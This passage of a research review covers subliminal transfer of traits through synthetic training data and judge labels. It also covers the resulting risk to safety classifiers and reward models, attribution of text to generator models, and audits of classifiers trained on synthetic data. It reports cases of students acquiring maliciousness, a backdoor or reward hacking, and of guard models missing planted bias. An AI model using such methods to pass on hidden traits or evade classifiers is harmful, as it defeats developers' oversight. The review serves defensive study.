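Ordinary judges state a choice instead of exposing their probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues had the prompted judge state its choice between two sequences, the figures fell to 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preference either didn't move or moved in the wrong direction. Judges that had acquired the preference through training gave mixed results. Their main result therefore shows that labels can pass on a preference, but not that labels from an ordinary judge usually do.

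In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented syllables or numbers and trained them by reinforcement learning, with a judge model's scores as the reward. The judge was built on the same model as the students and preferred one animal. The students' preferences moved toward that animal in 18 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals by a few percent, and the students' answers mostly stayed the same. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. They also report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed on such tendencies in some cases, and that these did appear in the students' answers.

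Numerical labels can also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a visual preference supplied numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student built on the same model and trained on those labels acquired part of the preference.

### The risk to classifiers and reward models

Safety classifiers are protected mainly because their base model often differs from the generator. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, student models named owls in 7% to 29% of answers when their own base model had written the numbers they were trained on, but in at most 2.1% when another model had. When the generator was prompted to be malicious, Qwen students gave malicious answers 45% of the time if the generator was also Qwen. The rate was below 1% in every pairing of different models. A Qwen-based classifier trained on Claude's dialogues therefore probably faces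 little risk from this effect.

The risk is higher if a developer makes a helpful-only version of a model, generates dialogues with it, and builds the classifier on the original. The generator and the classifier would then share most of their weights, and the generator would comply with harmful requests, a trait that matters for safety.

The training objective also affects the transfer of traits. In the number experiments, students learned to write what the generator wrote. Martin and Roger's classifier learns only to predict the label, so the text's small statistical irregularities affect it less directly. Sharma and colleagues' classifier also learns to predict the next word, which makes it more like the students in the experiments. The transfer's dependence on the system prompt offers little protection, because a classifier usually reads every conversation with the same instructions in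 training and in use.

For a classifier, the equivalent of loving wolves would be leniency that carries over from one topic to another. Suppose a generator treats break-ins as harmless but writes and labels only dialogues about chemistry. If a classifier trained on those dialogues then allowed a request to get into a neighbor's router, it would have learned a rule that none of them contained. This seems less likely than the animal result, because safety dialogues give a classifier much more to learn from than random numbers do, and that may keep it from learning a faint statistical pattern. But the effect isn't limited to animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a backdoor and a tendency to hack, though only in particular setups.

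Reward models may be more exposed, because developers have a reason to build them on the same model family as the chatbot they score. Magistrali and colleagues' training method also uses pairs in much the same way as a reward model does. But their ordinary judge did not pass on its preference, and Christian and colleagues' Llama-based reward model moved away from Llama's values even though Llama wrote most of its training text. Values already in the base model's weights therefore seem a more immediate concern for reward models than values hidden in unrelated data.

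### What content filtering can catch

A content filter can remove harmful text, explicit opinions and answers in the wrong format, but not a preference spread over thousands of examples, because no single example contains it. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two guard models on biased but benign-looking training text, and neither flagged any sample for the planted stereotype. The misses aren't really errors, because guard models check whether a text is harmful, not what a student model will learn from it.

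Some traits that seem hidden can be found by reading the data more closely. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a generator with a strong preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary questions. A judge that knew the preference removed every answer where it noticed a hint of it, but models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they were different from the generator. Later investigators found that people and language models could often identify the preference from subtle cues in the remaining text. A better filter might therefore catch much of what passes between different models, though it would find no such cues in the number sequences.

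Filtering can also introduce a preference. Feng and colleagues took pairs of responses from existing preference datasets and kept those in which a prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the better-rated response over the other. Student models trained on the selected pairs acquired the preference for owls with some of the datasets. The model that selected the pairs hadn't written or labeled any of them, so replacing model-written text with human text doesn't fully protect a developer who lets a biased model choose which examples to keep.

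A more reliable precaution is to use unrelated base models for the generator and the classifier, and to record which model wrote, labeled and filtered each example. Liu and colleagues also tested penalizing movement toward a specified trait during training. This reduced malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% in Qwen students with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task, but the developer has to know which trait to look for.

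## Detecting a generator's trace in data and classifiers

A developer who generates training data can record which model wrote each example. Someone who downloads a public dataset or uses another company's classifier often has no such record and has to infer where the text came from. Researchers can often identify the model that wrote a text, and they can usually tell whether a small classifier was trained on synthetic data. But neither finding shows that the classifier makes worse decisions, which a developer has to check by testing it on text from other generators and from people.

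### Identifying the model from its text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to tell five chat models apart: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five the same prompts and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each. On new responses, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, and accuracy was 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

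To find out where the signature lies, the team altered the responses in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words also put in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters put in random order instead | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
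| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Several features of the text seem to carry the signature. The classifier still does well when the words are in random order, so vocabulary alone is nearly enough to identify the generator. For example, GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". But the exact words aren't necessary, because paraphrasing replaces many of them and lowers the classifier's score by less than six points.

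Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a response also carries part of the signature. That is plausible, but a paraphrase or translation keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail as well as the meaning. A summary removes much of this, so the 58.1% is probably closer to what the content alone contributes. A developer can't remove the generator's trace by paraphrasing a dataset, because a new classifier can find it in the paraphrased text.

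These results are compatible with the evidence that models write alike, because two models can give very similar answers and still differ consistently in small ways, such as whether they begin with "Certainly". Attribution also depends only on differences between models, so a tidy register shared by all five wouldn't help tell them apart. The 97.1% therefore doesn't measure how far any of them is from human writing.

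Models trained on another model's responses also pick up its signature. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

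### Newer models and harder conditions

Two studies from October 2026 tested attribution on newer models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected text from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained on the oldest version of each and tested on new kinds of text, on later versions, or on both. Guessing among the five model families would be right 20% of the time.

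| Test text | Method of Sun and colleagues | Method of Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same versions | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Later versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Ko and colleagues' method adapts a separate copy of Qwen to predict each model family's text, then attributes a new text to the family whose copy predicts it best, rather than predicting the family directly. It compares the copies token by token and limits any one token's influence. This method is more robust than the older one, but both lose more accuracy on new model versions than on new kinds of text. An attribution tool therefore needs retraining as new models come out.

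In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler classifier to tell eight model families apart. Its accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after another model paraphrased the responses and the team removed their opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation. With only 50 words of this altered text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

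The classifier's accuracy also depended on the task. It was right about 95.3% of responses that gave advice or argued a case, but only 35.9% of those that rewrote a given text. Rewriting leaves the model fewer choices, so less of its signature appears. Safety data probably varies in the same way. A generator that invents a whole dialogue should leave a clearer trace than one that, as in *HaloGuard 1.0*, copies the length and tone of an existing prompt. A single short message, such as a simulated schoolteacher's message about her router, can't be attributed with much confidence, though thousands from one generator would be easier to attribute together.

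All these methods choose from a fixed list of models, so their results can be misleading when the true source isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, their classifier attributed 82.8% of its responses to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues tested whether such resemblances reveal a student's teacher. For six students with known teachers, their method attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of the text to the right teacher's family. It also attributed to Claude 85.2% of the text from Kimi K2.6, whose teacher, if any, is unknown. Kimi may have learned from Claude's output, but the two developers could also have arrived at a similar style independently.

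### Identifying a classifier trained on synthetic text

A safety classifier outputs a label or a probability, so there is no text to trace to a generator. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, looked for a trace in the probabilities instead. They built classifiers to judge whether film reviews are positive, sort news by topic and detect spam. For each task, they trained 50 classifiers on human text and 450 on text written partly or wholly by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral or ChatGLM3. They trained an equal number as references for the auditor. All the classifiers were built on BERT or DistilBERT, two small language models.

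Their idea was that a classifier trained on synthetic text will be unusually confident about synthetic text. The auditor sends it *n* synthetic texts with known labels and computes

confidence = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(correct label of text *i*)

If the result is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the training data was at least partly synthetic. The threshold comes from 20 reference classifiers, half trained on human text and half on partly or wholly synthetic data. An audit with 200 texts costs less than $2 in computing and works through any ordinary interface that returns probabilities.

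A variant uses human texts and measures how uncertain the classifier is about them. A third audit requires access to the classifier's weights. It learns five artificial inputs, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words, and trains a small model to recognize a synthetic-trained classifier from its reactions to them. This takes 100 reference classifiers and costs between $6 and $10. Guessing would be right half the time:

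| Training data of the synthetic-trained classifiers | Synthetic texts | Human texts | Learned inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator only | 88.2% | 93.2% | 98.9% |
| One generator, usually mixed with human text | 86.8% | 67.5% | 96.2% |

The audit with human texts does badly on mixtures because a classifier trained mostly on human text responds to human text much as any other classifier does. The audit with learned inputs still reached 89.2% when the training data mixed human text with text from all four generators.

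Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra confidence arises because a generator writes each text to fit a label, so its positive and negative reviews are easier to separate than real ones. If so, the audit may partly detect clear-cut training examples rather than model authorship. A classifier trained on human reviews chosen to be unambiguous might also fail the audit.

In most cases, the audit worked about as well when the auditor's synthetic text came from a different generator than the classifier's. But the auditor has to know the task and collect human data for it, and nobody has shown that the method works on modern guard models. Most of these are built on large language models, so training 20 reference classifiers would take a lot of compute. BERT and DistilBERT also predate ChatGPT, so the classifiers trained on human data had been exposed to almost no model-written text. A newer base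 model has probably been trained on plenty of it, which could make it harder to tell classifiers trained on human data from those trained on synthetic data.

### Why a trace doesn't prove a bias

Wu and colleagues made sure that their synthetic-trained classifiers were, on average, about as accurate as the human-trained ones, so the audits were detecting where the data came from, not a difference in overall accuracy. A trace can also be arbitrary. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that randomness in training can produce recognizable fingerprints even among models trained on identical data.

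A trace becomes a problem when it predicts the label and the classifier uses it. Profanity could be such a trace. In *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors, 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. A detector that treats profanity as a sign of hate would raise more false alarms on GPT-4's text. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's text might also learn that rule more easily, because non-hateful profanity is rarer there.

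Generators also differ in how they portray harm. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) compared generated cyberbullying conversations with ones that teenagers had role-played. GPT-4o toned down the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama 3.3's conversations were the closest to the teenagers' overall. A classifier trained on Grok-2's conversations might miss milder bullying, while one trained on GPT-4o's might flag ordinary teasing.

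A developer can check whether a shortcut is available by stripping out everything except the formatting, as Sun and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues then predicted who wrote each text, but the developer would try to predict whether each dialogue is harmful. If that works much better than chance, the formatting alone reveals the label. To check whether a classifier actually uses the shortcut, the developer can change only the formatting of some test dialogues and see whether the verdicts change.

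### Testing across generators

Those checks work only for habits that the developer has thought of. A broader test is to train three copies of the same base model, one on dialogues from generator A, one on dialogues from generator B and one on human dialogues, and then test each copy on all three kinds. These accuracies are invented:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on human dialogues |
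|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% | 74% |
| B | 90% | 94% | 76% |
| Human dialogues | 91% | 88% | 86% |

The last row shows that the generated dialogues are easier to classify than the human ones. The classifier in that row was trained only on human data, but it does better on dialogues from both generators than on human dialogues.

The four cells for A and B show how much each classifier learned that applies only to its own generator. Classifier A loses 8 points when it moves to B's dialogues, and classifier B loses 4 when it moves to A's. The average is

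½ [ (96 − 88) + (94 − 90) ] = 6 points

If B's dialogues are harder than A's, the extra difficulty adds to the first difference and subtracts the same amount from the second, so it cancels out. Crossed designs for studying judges use the same kind of comparison.

The last column shows that on human dialogues, the two classifiers trained on synthetic data score 12 and 10 points lower than the one trained on human data. On B's dialogues, however, classifier A scores the same as the human-trained classifier. In this example, most of the gap comes from something A and B have in common, so a developer who tested only on a second generator would miss it.

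With all nine cells, the developer can also explain why classifier A drops from 96% on its own generator's dialogues to 74% on human ones:

| Part of the drop | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage from training on A's dialogues | 96 − 91 | 5 |
| A's dialogues being easier | 91 − 86 | 5 |
| Loss on human dialogues | 86 − 74 | 12 |

A held-out set from generator A reveals only the 96%, and enlarging it would make that figure more precise without measuring the other eight cells. HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a similar problem in training simulated users. The same training method clearly improved results on 10,000 synthetic responses but did not meaningfully improve them on about 10,000 real ones, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have thought the method worked.

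The comparison is fair only if the three training sets have the same size, policy, topics and share of harmful examples, and if the same people label everything. Even then, the human-trained classifier may benefit from quirks that its test data shares with its training data, which would exaggerate the 12-point loss. Testing on a second human collection would help. The developer should report AUROC as well as accuracy, because in tests some detectors have ranked human conversations well but missed most attacks at the threshold set on synthetic data.

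### Published tests of this kind

Image researchers have used such tables for years. Torralba and Efros observed in 2011 that a model trained to recognize cars in one image collection may do badly on another. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test with large modern collections and a different training task, and found that on each collection, the best model was the one trained on it.

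No complete table seems to have been published for safety classifiers, but several studies report parts of one. The closest to a column for human data comes from cyberbullying detection, where *Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, 2025) reports 75.8% accuracy for classifiers trained on synthetic data and 81.5% for those trained on authentic data.

Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, make a similar comparison for course reviews. Their models detect which aspects of a course a review discusses, such as workload or clarity. On two collections of real student feedback, models trained only on synthetic reviews performed about 52% and 60% as well as models trained on real feedback. Training on synthetic reviews first and real ones afterward worked as well as or slightly better than training on real ones alone, with F1 scores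 of 0.784 versus 0.767 on one collection and 0.753 versus 0.751 on the other. The generator's style may not be the only cause of the gap for purely synthetic training, because generated reviews often don't match their labels, which could also lower the scores.

Most comparisons of guard models vary the source of the test data, not the training data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, scored existing guards separately on responses from ten chatbots. Llama Guard's F1 ranged from 44.4 on Llama 2's responses to 74.6 on Koala's. This gap may not come from Llama Guard's training data, because seven other guards, trained on different data, also had their lowest or second-lowest score on Llama 2's responses.

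One possible reason is that Llama 2 refused more often, leaving fewer harmful responses to find. F1 falls when harm is rare, even if the guard is just as good at recognizing it. Suppose a guard catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 86 if half the responses are harmful and 58 if only 5% are. F1 scores are therefore comparable across generators only if every test set has the same share of harmful examples.

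*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often a guard changed its verdict on a response when retrieved documents were added to the conversation. Responses from one Gemma model produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for GPT-OSS-20B. This pattern is harder to explain by some responses being difficult for all guards, since stability depended on the combination of guard and generator. The guards differ in their base models and policies as well as their training data, so the result doesn't show that training on a particular generator's text caused the pattern.

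The human-trained row is the hardest part of the full experiment because harmful human dialogues are scarce. A developer who can collect only a few hundred of them should use them for testing. In the invented table, this test would still reveal the drop from 96% to 74%. It wouldn't show how much of the drop comes from human dialogues being harder to classify, but the developer would know not to expect 96% accuracy on real users' conversations.
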